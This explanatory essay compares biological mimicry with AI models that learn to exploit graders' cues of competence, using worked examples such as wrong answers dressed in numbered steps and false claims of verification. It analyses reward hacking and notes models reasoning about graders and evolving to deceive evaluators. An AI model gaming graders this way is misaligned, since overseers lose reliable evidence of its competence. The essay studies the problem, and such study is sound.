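# What mimicry theory predicts about AI models that exploit graders' cues of competence

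## Mimicry in nature and in the grading of AI models

Mimicry is a resemblance that persists because of its effect on an onlooker. Many hoverflies have the black and yellow bands of wasps but cannot sting. Birds that have learned to avoid wasps tend to avoid these flies too, so the flies that look most like wasps survive more often and pass on the pattern. The naturalist Henry Walter Bates described similar cases among Amazonian butterflies in 1862. Biologists, and later game theorists, have since learned much about when imitation helps the mimic and when it stops helping.

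Something similar can happen when people train AI models. Developers improve a language model partly by grading its answers, but a grader often cannot tell whether an answer is right. The grader can see the answer's length, its headings, its confident tone, and perhaps a claim that the model checked the result. These are cues of competence, features that a grader treats as evidence that the answer is good. A model trained on such grades can end up producing the cues without the competence. If that is a form of mimicry, the theory should predict what happens next, including whether graders learn to discount a copied cue and what could make it trustworthy again.

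The wasp example has three parties. The hoverfly is the mimic, which shows a feature without the quality that normally goes with it. The bird is the receiver, which acts on the feature. The wasp is the original, which has the quality, a sting, that makes the feature worth heeding. Biologists call the wasp the "model", but this report uses "original" to avoid confusion with AI models.

Receivers can be hard to fool. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, scanned real flies and wasps, blended the scans by computer and fixed the printed insects to the lids of small dishes in a wood near Cambridge. Wild great tits found a mealworm under every fly and nothing under the wasps. On the first day the birds showed no preference, but after three weeks 88% of the first dishes they opened carried the fly. The researchers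 then added the blended insects, all of them hiding a mealworm, and within about ten days the birds could tell even a blend that was 75% wasp from the full wasp. They still left the 75% wasps until later than the cruder imitations, so closer resemblance gave more protection even against a receiver that could tell the mimic from the wasp. Crab spiders and mantises discriminated less well than birds, so a mimic's success depends on the receiver. The birds risked only a little wasted time, since a printed wasp does not sting.

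### Resemblance that repels and resemblance that attracts

Batesian mimics have no defence of their own but resemble a species that does, as hoverflies resemble wasps. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020) treats this as a conflict of interest. A bird that is fooled loses a meal, and the wasps lose some of their protection because each harmless fly in wasp colours makes the warning less reliable. The mimics' own advantage also shrinks as they become more common. Müllerian mimicry involves no such conflict. Several defended species share one warning, as bees and wasps share black and yellow, so predators have only one pattern to learn.

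Both kinds of warning keep the receiver away, but other mimics attract it. Roughly a third of the orchid species that botanists have studied give their pollinators nothing, according to *Deceptive Cypripedium calceolus shares more floral scent compounds with co-flowering rewarding species*, and some 60% of those exploit insects in search of food. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Batesian mimicry in the nonrewarding saprophytic orchid Danxiaorchis yangii*, studied one of them in a Chinese nature reserve. The orchid has yellow flowers with a purple blotch, much like those of *Lysimachia alfredi*, a nearby plant that offers small bees edible pollen. The orchid's pollen comes in clumps that bees cannot eat. In tests with flowers behind glass, the bees came to both plants by sight and did not distinguish them before landing. After landing, a bee spent 30 to 40 seconds gathering pollen on the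 *Lysimachia* but left the orchid after two to five seconds, which was still long enough to carry the orchid's pollen away.

Biologists do not agree on what to call this. Luo and colleagues use "Batesian" for both the orchid and the hoverfly because in each case the receiver mistakes the mimic for the original. In a review summarised by the University of Cambridge Department of Zoology (2017), the zoologist Gabriel Jamie classifies mimics by whether they signal harm or benefit to the receiver and whether the signal is true. Under this scheme, a false signal of benefit is aggressive mimicry. Jamie's example is the egg of the cuckoo finch, which resembles the egg of the bird whose nest it occupies. Jamie proposes the name "rewarding mimicry" for cases where the signal of benefit is true, as when several species of nectar-bearing flowers have come to look alike.

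Grading resembles the mimicry found in flowers. A grader looks for good answers and gives them high scores, so a poor answer benefits when the grader accepts it, whereas a hoverfly benefits when the bird leaves it alone. Several good answers that share a clear layout correspond to the nectar-bearing flowers, and a poor answer in the same layout corresponds to the orchid.

Whether a receiver approaches or avoids a mimic also affects what it can find out. A bird that avoids a hoverfly never discovers that the fly was harmless. A bee that lands on the orchid discovers within seconds that it has no food, and can in principle learn from this. Like the bee, a grader who cannot check an answer accepts what is offered, but like the bird, the grader gets no evidence of the mistake. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a user who tries the answer out or an expert who reviews the grades.

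### Cues and signals

Biologists distinguish signals from cues, though they have disagreed about how. *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry* (de Solan and Aubier, 2019) classifies a trait by why it evolved. In prey, a signal is a trait that evolved mainly because predators reacted to it, while a cue is an informative trait that evolved mainly for other reasons. Communication theorists instead define a signal as information for an intended receiver and a cue as information that leaks to an unintended one. The paper objects that "intended" makes little sense here because evolution has no intentions.

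The same trait can therefore be a cue in the original and a signal in the mimic. Wasps' long antennae evolved for reasons unrelated to predators. Some hoverflies have short antennae but imitate a wasp's by waving their darkened front legs, a behavior that evolved because of its effect on predators. De Solan and Aubier concede that cues and signals are hard to tell apart in the field, since most traits serve several purposes and few researchers have measured how much each purpose contributed.

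*From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) starts from the prevailing view that many signalling systems grew out of existing cues. In its digital population of predators and prey, the predators quickly evolved to respond to such cues. Once receivers respond to a cue, a third party can exploit that response.

Written answers fit this history fairly well. People who understand a problem often have more to say about it and can say it in order, so length and structure were cues that carried some information about competence before anyone trained a model on grades. When a model numbers its steps because graders have scored numbered steps highly, the steps have become a signal. A reader cannot tell a cue from a signal by the text alone, because they differ in how the feature got there.

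### How grades shape an AI model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns questions into answers. A grader scores the policy's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over many rounds, any feature that reliably raises the score becomes more common in the policy's answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main sources of these scores.

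The first is human preference. People read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual formula gives each answer a score *r* and lets the difference between two scores determine the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The formula has no place for the reason behind a preference. If people chose an answer because it was tidier, tidiness earns points, whether or not it had anything to do with being right. The reward model then stands in for the people, and training seeks the policy π that maximises

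$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *x* is a question and *y* the policy's answer. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from π_ref, a fixed model that usually serves as its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy can go in pursuit of the score, but it does not distinguish a drift towards better answers from a drift towards better-looking ones.

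An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade answers in place of people or a reward model, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an influential set of instructions from MT-Bench, a test for chat models. Under these instructions, the judge must ignore length but consider depth and level of detail. A long answer can display both more easily than a short one, so the judge may still favor length to some degree. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use an automatic checker instead, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. Tone is much less likely to affect a checker's score, but a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to sound reasoning and a lucky guess.

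These scores are all proxy rewards, which stand in for the quality that developers care about but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while true quality stays the same or falls. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter formal definition, from Skalse and co-authors, under which true performance has to fall. The broader definition suits competence cues better, because a policy that adds headings to its wrong answers raises its score without making those answers any more wrong. Its users still become less able to tell which answers to trust.

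According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality early in training. Continued training pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the grader's training data, where surface features can come to dominate the score. They also argue that the optimizer favours these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

### A correct answer, a wrong answer and a grader

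Suppose someone asks a model how many zeros 1,000 factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, ends in. The answer is 249. Each zero requires a factor of 5, and 200 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are multiples of 5. Of these, 40 are multiples of 25 and contribute a second factor of 5, 8 are multiples of 125 and contribute a third, and one is a multiple of 625 and contributes a fourth. A common mistake is to count only one factor from each multiple of 5 and answer 200.

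One answer has numbered steps, the result 249 in bold and a statement that the result has been verified. A second has the same layout and the same statement, but its result is 200. A grader who does not know the method and has two minutes gives both answers 8 out of 10. The grader gives 5 to a third answer, which reads only "249, I think".

| | Wasp and hoverfly | *Lysimachia* and orchid | Grading |
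|---|---|---|---|
| Original | wasp | *Lysimachia alfredi* | the laid-out answer that is right |
| Mimic | hoverfly | *Danxiaorchis yangii* | the laid-out answer that is wrong |
| Receiver | bird | small bee | grader |
| Visible feature | black and yellow bands | yellow flower with a purple blotch | steps, bold result, claim of checking |
| Hidden quality | sting | edible pollen | correctness |
| What the mimic gains | the bird leaves it alone | the bee carries its pollen | a high score, which makes such answers more frequent |

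Under these invented grades, training would favor the layout over correctness. A policy that writes plainly averages 5 points whether it gets 60% or 90% of such questions right. If it learns the layout and stays at 60%, it averages 8. Real graders catch some errors, so correctness normally raises the grade, but only to the extent that graders can detect it.

Game theorists call this kind of outcome partial pooling, in which different kinds of sender give the same signal and the receiver treats them alike. Casey and colleagues use the term for both Batesian and Müllerian mimicry. Wang and colleagues describe a similar outcome in AI grading. They argue that a grader compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

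The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, wasps and hoverflies are separate species, whereas a single policy writes both right and wrong answers, though there are also butterfly species whose toxic and palatable members look the same. Second, a wrong answer need not copy any particular right answer, only look like good answers in general. Luo and colleagues describe something similar in another group of orchids, whose flowers look as if they offer food without imitating any one plant and depend mostly on inexperienced insects. There is a larger dispute over whether training resembles natural selection closely enough for the theory's predictions to apply.

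The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) define mimicry in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. The original has an observable feature that normally indicates some underlying feature, and the mimic has a similar observable feature. The resemblance is mimicry if the best explanation for it is how receivers respond to the observable feature, given what it indicates in the original, and the underlying feature in the mimic does not directly explain it. An earlier blog post, *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), describes the mimic's feature as "selected or designed" to resemble the original's, which could include products of training as well as of evolution.

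Whether the steps in the factorial answers are mimicry depends on why they are there. They are part of the competence if writing them out helps the policy to count correctly, but mimicry if training established them because graders liked them. On Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition, the latter is mimicry even when the answer is right, since a mimic may happen to have the underlying feature. For grading, it is more practical to use "mimic" only for poor answers that look competent, because those are the answers whose scores mislead. The broader definition does suggest an experiment, which is to train the policy against a grader that ignores layout and see whether the layout fades.

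None of this requires an intention to deceive. The hoverfly does not plan its mimicry, and Schwitzgebel and Pober do not require that anyone try to mislead the receiver. The philosophical paper *Deception as Mimicry* goes further, using an account of mimicry to defend a functional theory of deception, which considers what a trait is for rather than what its bearer intends. A policy can come to exploit a grader's cues merely because outputs that show them score higher. Wang and colleagues note that some AI models can also reason about how their graders work. A model that did so might find the rewarded cues sooner, but a model that could not reason this way could still learn to exploit them without planning to.

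### Work that joins the two fields

Few authors have brought mimicry theory and AI together, and most of those who have were studying questions other than grading. Schwitzgebel and Pober ask whether a machine's humanlike behaviour is evidence of consciousness. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, study artificial agents that have to learn to communicate from scratch. A useful signal from outside gives the listening agents a reason to respond, and the speaking agents can then copy it. Hoverfly mimicry also depends on an original, but here speaker and listener share a goal, so neither gains by misleading the other. Cope and McBurney also list earlier simulations of deceptive mimicry between virtual predators and prey in artificial ecosystems.

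*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is closer to grading. It treats an AI's evolutionary success as the sum of two independent parts, real capability and the ability to deceive evaluators, so evolution raises both. In this account, replacing human judgement with objective criteria would not end reward hacking, though it could remove the pressure to deceive people. The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which rules out any trade-off between capability and deception. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates models that have to pass tests of their values, but mentions mimicry only in passing.

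None of this work measures how a grader's trust in layout or tone changes as imitations spread. Predictions about this come from models of insects, flowers and job markets. The evidence to compare with them comes mostly from AI researchers who were studying reward hacking, not mimicry.

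## The case that a cue fails once imitations are common

Bates supposed that a predator that had tried an unpalatable species would afterwards avoid that species and its palatable mimic (Palmer, Tan and colleagues, 2018, *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes*). But predators can also learn from the mimics. A bird that catches a palatable butterfly in warning colours has some reason to try the next one, and this happens more often the more mimics there are for each original. Each added mimic therefore weakens the warning for mimics and originals alike.

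Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a form does worse as it becomes more common. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, list deceptive mimicry as one of three types of negative frequency dependence that can preserve several forms within a population. One of their examples is damselflies, because in many species some females have male colours. Mating can last for hours and takes time from feeding and laying eggs, so a female may benefit from being mistaken for a male. The disguise should work less well as more females have it, and the population may settle at a mixture of both kinds of female.

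When mimics dilute a signal, receivers can ignore it or look more closely. Casey and colleagues expect that, once mimics are common enough, selection will favour receivers that discriminate better over those that keep using the old signal. The originals lose their protection if receivers ignore the signal, but can keep it if receivers learn to tell them from the mimics.

### When acting on a cue stops paying

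Smyth, Pearce and Oaten (1975), in *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory*, connected the problem to the statistical theory of decisions made on uncertain evidence. The basic calculation applies to a grader as well as to a bird.

Let *q* be the share of answers that are good. A good answer shows the cue with probability *a*, and a bad one shows it with probability *b*. The grader gains *B* by accepting a good answer and loses *C* by accepting a bad one, and a rejected answer counts as zero. Out of all answers, a share *qa* are good and show the cue, while a share (1−*q*)*b* are bad and show it. A grader who accepts every answer with the cue therefore gains, on average per answer,

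$$qaB - (1-q)bC$$

This is positive, and accepting pays, when

$$\frac{qa}{(1-q)\,b} > \frac{C}{B}$$

The left side is the odds that an answer with the cue is good. It equals *q*/(1−*q*), the odds before the grader has looked for the cue, times *a*/*b*, the ratio of how often good and bad answers show it. Imitation raises *b*, so every additional bad answer with the cue lowers the odds for all the answers that have it.

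A bird deciding whether to attack a banded insect makes the same calculation with the signs changed. If *B* is the benefit of eating a fly and *C* is the harm from a wasp's sting, the bird should start attacking banded insects once the ratio of flies to wasps exceeds *C*/*B*.

Suppose the cue is the layout from the factorial example, with numbered steps and the result in bold. Of 1,000 answers, 600 are right, so *q* is 0.6, and 80% of the right answers have the layout. The grader loses 2 points for accepting a wrong answer and gains 1 for accepting a right one, so an answer is worth accepting only if the odds that it is right are at least 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the grader ignores the layout, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and the grader should accept nothing. Whether the layout helps depends on how many of the 400 wrong answers also have it.

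| Share of wrong answers with the layout (*b*) | Right answers with it | Wrong answers with it | Chance that a laid-out answer is right | Chance that a plain answer is right | Net points from accepting all laid-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 480 | 80 | 86% | 27% | +320 |
| 0.4 | 480 | 160 | 75% | 33% | +160 |
| 0.6 | 480 | 240 | 67% | 43% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 480 | 280 | 63% | 50% | −80 |
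| 0.8 | 480 | 320 | 60% | 60% | −160 |
| 0.9 | 480 | 360 | 57% | 75% | −240 |

The cue fails in three stages as *b* rises. From *b* = 0.6 it is **insufficient**, because the grader no longer gains by accepting a laid-out answer, even though it is still more likely to be right than a plain one. At *b* = 0.8 it is **uninformative**, because right and wrong answers show it equally often. Above 0.8 it is **reversed**, and a laid-out answer is less likely to be right than a plain one. At *b* = 0.9 the grader would do best to reject the laid-out answers and accept the plain ones, of which 120 are right and 40 wrong.

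Only *a* and *b* determine when a cue becomes uninformative or reversed. When it becomes insufficient also depends on *q* and on how much the grader loses from errors. For a grader who loses little by accepting a wrong answer, the cue may never become insufficient.

The table also shows why a grader's behaviour can be a poor guide to how informative a cue still is. As *b* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the layout loses half its value to the grader, but the grader's best policy stays the same. A grader who keeps accepting laid-out answers over this range may therefore have noticed the imitations. Accuracy among laid-out answers can also mislead, because it depends on *q*. If training raised the share of right answers to 80% while *b* also rose to 0.8, then 80% of laid-out answers would be right and the layout might seem trustworthy, but 80% of plain answers would be right as well. Cue validity is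 how much seeing the cue changes the probability that the answer is good, so here it would be zero. Measuring it requires comparing answers that have the cue with answers that lack it.

### Mimics with and without their originals

The best-known field test compared places where the mimicked species lives with places where it does not. Coral snakes are highly venomous and have red, yellow and black rings. Several harmless kingsnakes have similar rings, and some live outside the coral snakes' range. Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig, in *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, predicted that the rings would protect harmless snakes from predators only where coral snakes also lived.

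The researchers made snakes from wire and modelling clay, which keeps the tooth marks of whatever bites it. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) reports about 1,200 replicas at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, with 22 sites within the range of coral snakes and 18 outside it. The researchers placed the replicas in threes, one with rings, one with lengthwise stripes in the same colours and one plain brown, to distinguish a fear of coral snakes from a general dislike of bright colours. Karin Pfennig then scored the tooth marks without knowing where each replica had been.

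If predators had ignored the pattern, the ringed snakes would have received a third of the attacks. In the coral snakes' range in Arizona, their share was about 13%, according to Endeavors, the research magazine of the University of North Carolina. Outside the range, it was about 50% in Arizona and 65% in North Carolina. Some of the Arizona sites were at different heights on a single mountainside, no more than about three miles apart. The ringed snakes' share of attacks also rose gradually farther north and at higher altitudes, as coral snakes became rarer.

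The gradual rise bears most directly on frequency dependence, since the main comparison is only between areas with some originals and areas with none. The figures of 50% and 65% are also well above a third, which suggests that predators outside the range preferred the rings rather than merely ignoring them. One possible explanation is that every ringed snake they meet is edible, so the rings have become a sign of food. In the terms used above, the cue would then be reversed.

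The predators' avoidance of ringed snakes is probably inherited, as the Pfennigs think, since a predator that attacks a coral snake may not survive to learn from it. Predators that attack ringed snakes leave fewer offspring only where coral snakes live. So a population of receivers can come to heed or discount a cue without any individual changing its behavior. Something similar could happen to graders if developers replaced the reward models that gave high scores to bad answers.

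Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, came closer to testing the effect of relative numbers. They studied two tropical butterflies, *Adelpha iphiclus*, which is probably toxic, and its mimic *Adelpha serpa*. They recorded 84 originals and one mimic at a site in Ecuador, and 36 originals and 22 mimics at a site in Costa Rica. In each country they put out 500 paper copies of each species for four days and counted the copies with beak marks.

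| | Originals recorded | Mimics recorded | Attacks on copies of the original | Attacks on copies of the mimic | Attacks on a palatable species with a different pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 84 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Costa Rica | 36 | 22 | 30 | 56 | 52 |

Where mimics were rare, birds treated the two species alike. Where mimics made up 38% of the two species' combined numbers, birds attacked them as often as ordinary palatable prey. Mimics may have been even more common during the Costa Rican experiment, when the researchers recorded three adult mimics and no adult originals. In an earlier cage experiment, which Jane Brower published in 1960, birds also ate more of the palatable mimics as the share of unpalatable originals fell, but the mimics still had some protection when they made up 60% of the total.

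The comparison calls for caution because it rests on two sites, birds in Ecuador attacked far fewer copies of every kind, and the researchers inferred the toxicity of *A. iphiclus* from its caterpillars' food plants without measuring it in adults. The Costa Rican result also differs from the classical argument in one respect, because the original kept its protection. If birds there had simply stopped trusting the pattern, they would have attacked the original as freely as the mimic. The two species differ slightly in the white of their wings, and the birds seem to have used this difference to tell them apart. This fits Casey and colleagues' expectation that common mimics lead to better discrimination.

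The swallowtail *Papilio polytes* gives weaker evidence. Some of its females resemble a toxic relative, and the rest look like the males. Palmer and colleagues first placed 1,792 paper butterflies in Singapore's forests and parks. Birds attacked only 1.9% of them and showed no clear preference, with 6 attacks on mimetic females, 9 on the other females, 4 on males and 13 on the toxic relative. The researchers then made 120 copies with live mealworms as bodies and mounted them on springs so that they moved in the wind. Birds attacked 24 of the 60 mimics and 34 of the 60 non-mimics, a difference in the expected direction that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068).

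Earlier studies of the same butterfly found more evidence that mimicry protects it. Palmer and colleagues note that among wild-caught butterflies, 28–29% of the toxic originals and of the mimetic females had beak marks on their wings, compared with 53% of the non-mimetic females. Seven caged birds also ate fewer mimics after researchers fed them the toxic original.

None of these studies varied the number of mimics, so they can help show whether the resemblance protects, but not when it stops protecting. Still, the local numbers are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, in which mimics lose their protection once they are common. A survey in Singapore had found about ten *P. polytes* for each toxic original in fragmented forest and about seventeen in mature forest, though not all of these were mimics. Two of the four sites in the second experiment had no known originals. Birds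 there attacked 13 of 30 mimics and 17 of 30 non-mimics, compared with 11 and 17 at the other two sites. The samples are much too small to show whether the absence of originals mattered, but they do not show the reversal that the Pfennigs found in snakes.

### Rarity among the mimics themselves

Rarity can help a mimic in two ways that are easily confused. Falk and colleagues distinguish them by which ratio matters. In deceptive mimicry, a mimic benefits when there are few mimics for each original. But a receiver may also learn to recognise whichever form it meets most often, which gives a rare form an advantage over a common one whether or not it resembles anything else.

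The standard example is the orchid *Dactylorhiza sambucina*, which has either yellow or purple flowers and offers no nectar. Gigord and colleagues (2001) put out potted plants with the two colours in different proportions. Bumblebees that found no nectar in the more common colour seem to have learned to avoid it and to have visited the rarer one more, so each colour did relatively better when it was rare. In *Is the colour dimorphism in Dactylorhiza sambucina maintained by differential seed viability*, Jersáková, Kindlmann and Renner (2006) report that the two colours set fruit equally well when 61% of the plants were yellow, fairly close to the average of 53% in 174 natural populations.

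Jersáková and colleagues then looked for the same effect in 22 wild populations in the Czech Republic, where the share of yellow plants ranged from 7% to 65%. They measured how much pollen insects had removed from and delivered to plants of each colour. Neither amount depended on how common the colour was, except in one very unbalanced population. Gigord supervised Juillet's 2006 thesis, *Evolutionary ecology of the colour-dimorphic rewardless orchid Dactylorhiza sambucina*. In it, Juillet found that artificial populations with more varied colours were no better pollinated, and concluded that biologists were far from understanding the polymorphism.

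One reason for the difference between pots and meadows may be that meadows contain flowers with nectar. *Double floral mimicry and the magnet species effect in dimorphic co-flowering species* (Pellegrino, Bellusci and Musacchio, 2008) describes an experiment in an Italian population where the orchids grow among yellow and blue violets, which offer nectar. The researchers removed different combinations of colours from 12 plots. Each orchid colour set more fruit where violets of a similar colour remained, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two. Orchids did worst where the only violets were the other colour, presumably because those violets drew the bees away.

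This supports the claim that mimics depend on their originals, but not the claim that orchids of a rare colour do better. The first claim also has exceptions. In the Czech populations, insects took less pollen from yellow orchids where yellow nectar flowers were abundant. The most common of these flowers was the cowslip, which bumblebees can easily tell from the orchid by colour.

Better field evidence that rarity is an advantage comes from a harmless sea snake near Nouméa in New Caledonia, which can be black, banded or something in between. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports surveys from 18 consecutive years. More young or immigrant snakes of a given form joined the population when that form was unusually rare, and fewer joined when it was unusually common. The researchers attribute this pattern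 to mimicry, but a correlation between years cannot establish what predators had learned.

### What the argument implies for graders

None of these biologists wrote about AI, so applying their work to grading is an inference. If graders learn from their mistakes, a cue should help an answer less as more poor answers show it. For a grader who only accepts or rejects, the change could come suddenly, when the cue is no longer enough to justify accepting an answer. It would be more gradual for a group of graders with different tolerances for error, or for a grader who gives scores. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that an answer is right, the cue should add ln(*a*/*b*) to it. In the example above, that is a bonus of 1.39 at *b* = 0.2, 0.29 at *b* = 0.6 and nothing at *b* = 0.8, with a small penalty at higher values of *b*.

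The argument also suggests where training might settle. As long as graders accept laid-out answers, training makes the layout more common among wrong ones. If graders stop accepting them at *b* = 0.6, the layout no longer raises the score, so training no longer favours it. If its use then falls, graders do better by accepting it again. With graders who adjust quickly enough, *b* should therefore stay near 0.6, much as the two kinds of damselfly may persist side by side. At that level the layout no longer helps graders, because accepting laid-out answers gives them no better result than rejecting every answer. If graders never adjust, nothing in this account stops *b* from rising towards 1.

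A loss of trust would harm competent answers most. Before the imitations spread, the grader accepted 480 of the 600 right answers. Once *b* passes 0.6, it should reject all 480, although they are as good as before. It already rejected the 120 plain right answers, so no right answer now gets through. Mimics harm wasps and coral snakes in the same way in the classical theory. The loss of trust could also hinder training, because a policy that learned to give more right answers in the same layout would get no credit until the improvement was large enough to bring the odds back above 2 to 1.

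The Costa Rican butterflies suggest a less harmful outcome, in which graders respond to imitation by checking answers more closely. A grader who checked one of the numbered steps might catch many of the wrong answers and still accept most of the right ones. An experiment could distinguish this response from general distrust of the layout by recording marks for right and wrong answers separately. Among answers that use the layout, distrust should lower the marks of right and wrong ones alike, while closer checking should lower mainly those of the wrong ones.

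Both responses require receivers to discover their mistakes, and two simulation studies suggest when receivers stop trying. In *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry*, Dill (1975) simulated predators that sample fewer suspicious prey when originals are relatively common and when other food is plentiful. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* suggests that mimics may do much less damage to a warning when predators have enough else to eat, because those predators don't need to find out how reliable the warning is. Similarly, if a grader who has given up on laid-out answers rejects them without checking, the grader will not notice later improvements, and the distrust may outlast the imitations that caused it.

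If a cue reversed, competent writers would have a reason to abandon it, as may have happened with polished prose in some scientific papers. In the example, plain answers become worth accepting once *b* passes 0.85. But plainness is at least as easy to copy as numbered steps. If graders began to reward it, training would make it more common among wrong answers too, and the odds that a plain answer is correct would start to fall.

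## The case that a cue stays useful despite imitation

Many mimics are poor copies. Chittka and Osorio (2007) note that hoverflies often look to people like little more than caricatures of wasps. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, note that most harmless snakes in the American tropics that resemble coral snakes do so only roughly. A crude copy would give no protection if predators had stopped heeding the warning, so the survival of so many crude copies suggests that a warning can keep working long after other species have imitated it.

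Crude mimics may also survive for other reasons. Kikuchi and Pfennig review 11 hypotheses, and under some of them the survival of crude mimics is only weak evidence that the warning is valuable. For example, predators may not see the flaws that people see, or the mimics may not have had time to improve. The hypothesis with the most support is relaxed selection, in which predators treat a range of imperfect mimics like the original, so a better copy is no better protected. But Kikuchi and Pfennig add that biologists have evaluated only a few cases thoroughly.

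### Cues that come in degrees

In the earlier example, an answer either had the layout or lacked it, so the grader could only trust the layout or not. But most cues of competence vary in degree, so a grader can respond to imitation by requiring a stronger cue.

Signal detection theory describes this choice. Lynn (2005) pictures a predator that places a threshold on a continuum of prey appearance. For a grader, let *x* be how well organised an answer is. Suppose that bad answers average 0 on this scale and good answers average *d*, and that both vary around their averages in a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. A given *x* is then *e*^(*dx* − *d*²/2) times as likely in a good answer as in a bad one. This number takes the place of *a*/*b* in the acceptance rule, and the grader does best to accept every answer above the cut-off

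$$x^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-q)\,C}{q\,B}$$

As before, *q* is the share of good answers, *B* the gain from accepting a good one and *C* the loss from accepting a bad one. If rejecting a good answer does harm of its own, that harm counts towards *B*. The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second raises the cut-off when bad answers are common or costly and lowers it when good answers are common or valuable. With *d* = 2 and *q* = 0.6, the costs have a large effect:

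| Loss from a bad answer relative to gain from a good one (*C*/*B*) | Cut-off | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.35 | 99% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 94% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 89% | 21% |
| 2 | 1.14 | 80% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.95 | 52% | 3% |

All five graders see the same answers and use the cue as well as possible. The first accepts nearly two-thirds of the bad answers because wrongly accepting one does so little harm.

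Better imitation brings the two averages closer together, which lowers *d*. For a grader with *C*/*B* = 2, accepting everything would lose 200 points per 1,000 answers. Using the best cut-off gains about 380 points at *d* = 2, 180 at *d* = 1 and 60 at *d* = 0.5. The cue loses most of its value, but some remains as long as good answers score higher on average. The grader can always raise the cut-off until the evidence is strong enough, unlike in the all-or-nothing example, where the layout became worthless to the grader while it was still informative.

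That guarantee depends on good and bad answers varying equally. If training produced some bad answers with extreme amounts of structure, bad answers might have twice the spread of good ones. With *d* = 2, a reading of 2 would still be about three times as likely in a good answer as in a bad one, but a reading of 5 would be only half as likely. The grader should then distrust the most heavily structured answers.

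The formula also assumes that the grader knows *q*, *d* and the costs. Lynn suggests that inexperienced animals may be able to tell two kinds of prey apart and still not know how to respond to each.

### Why a crude imitation can be enough

Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, used a signal detection model to calculate how much a mimic gains by looking more like the species it copies. Beyond a certain resemblance, it gains little or nothing if that species is harmful to attack, if the mimic has little value as food, or if mimics are relatively rare. A vague likeness to a very dangerous species is therefore usually enough to deter predators.

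Strict graders put more pressure on a policy to perfect its imitation. Suppose a policy gets better at organising its wrong answers while the grader's cut-off stays the same. The most lenient grader in the table accepts 64% of wrong answers when they average 0 on the scale, 91% when they average 1 and 99% when they average 2, as the good answers do. The grader with *C*/*B* = 2 accepts 13%, 44% and 80%. Moving the average from 1 to 2 therefore raises acceptance by 8 percentage points with the lenient grader and 36 with the stricter one.

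Applying Sherratt's result to grading requires matching the bird's mistake to the grader's. A bird that mistakes a wasp for a fly gets stung, and the corresponding mistake for a grader is to reject a good answer. In both cases, when misjudging the original has serious consequences, the receiver treats anything that looks roughly like it as genuine.

In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) tested the effect of a harsher penalty for attacking an original on 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln. Each participant saw a series of 30 small rectangles made of blue and yellow pixels and chose whether to attack or skip each one. Each pixel had a 50% chance of being blue in the originals and a chance anywhere from 20% to 80% in the mimics. Attacking a mimic earned a point. Attacking an original lost a point and triggered a wristband,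 which gave some participants a mild electric shock and only vibrated for the others.

Participants avoided 93% of the originals, with no significant difference between the two groups. But people who risked a shock also left alone mimics that looked less like the originals. The mimics they spared deviated from an even mix of colours by about 5.6 percentage points more than those the other group spared. They also hesitated longer before attacking the rectangles closest to an even mix.

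This is good evidence that penalties can affect how receivers treat doubtful cases, though it comes from only 30 people playing a short game. Evidence from animals is less clear. Pike and Burman cite an experiment in which great tits met artificial prey at two levels of bitterness. Mimics of the more bitter prey survived somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of salamanders found no relation between how poisonous the originals were and how closely the mimics resembled them. Pike and Burman suggest that the penalties in some earlier work may have been too mild.

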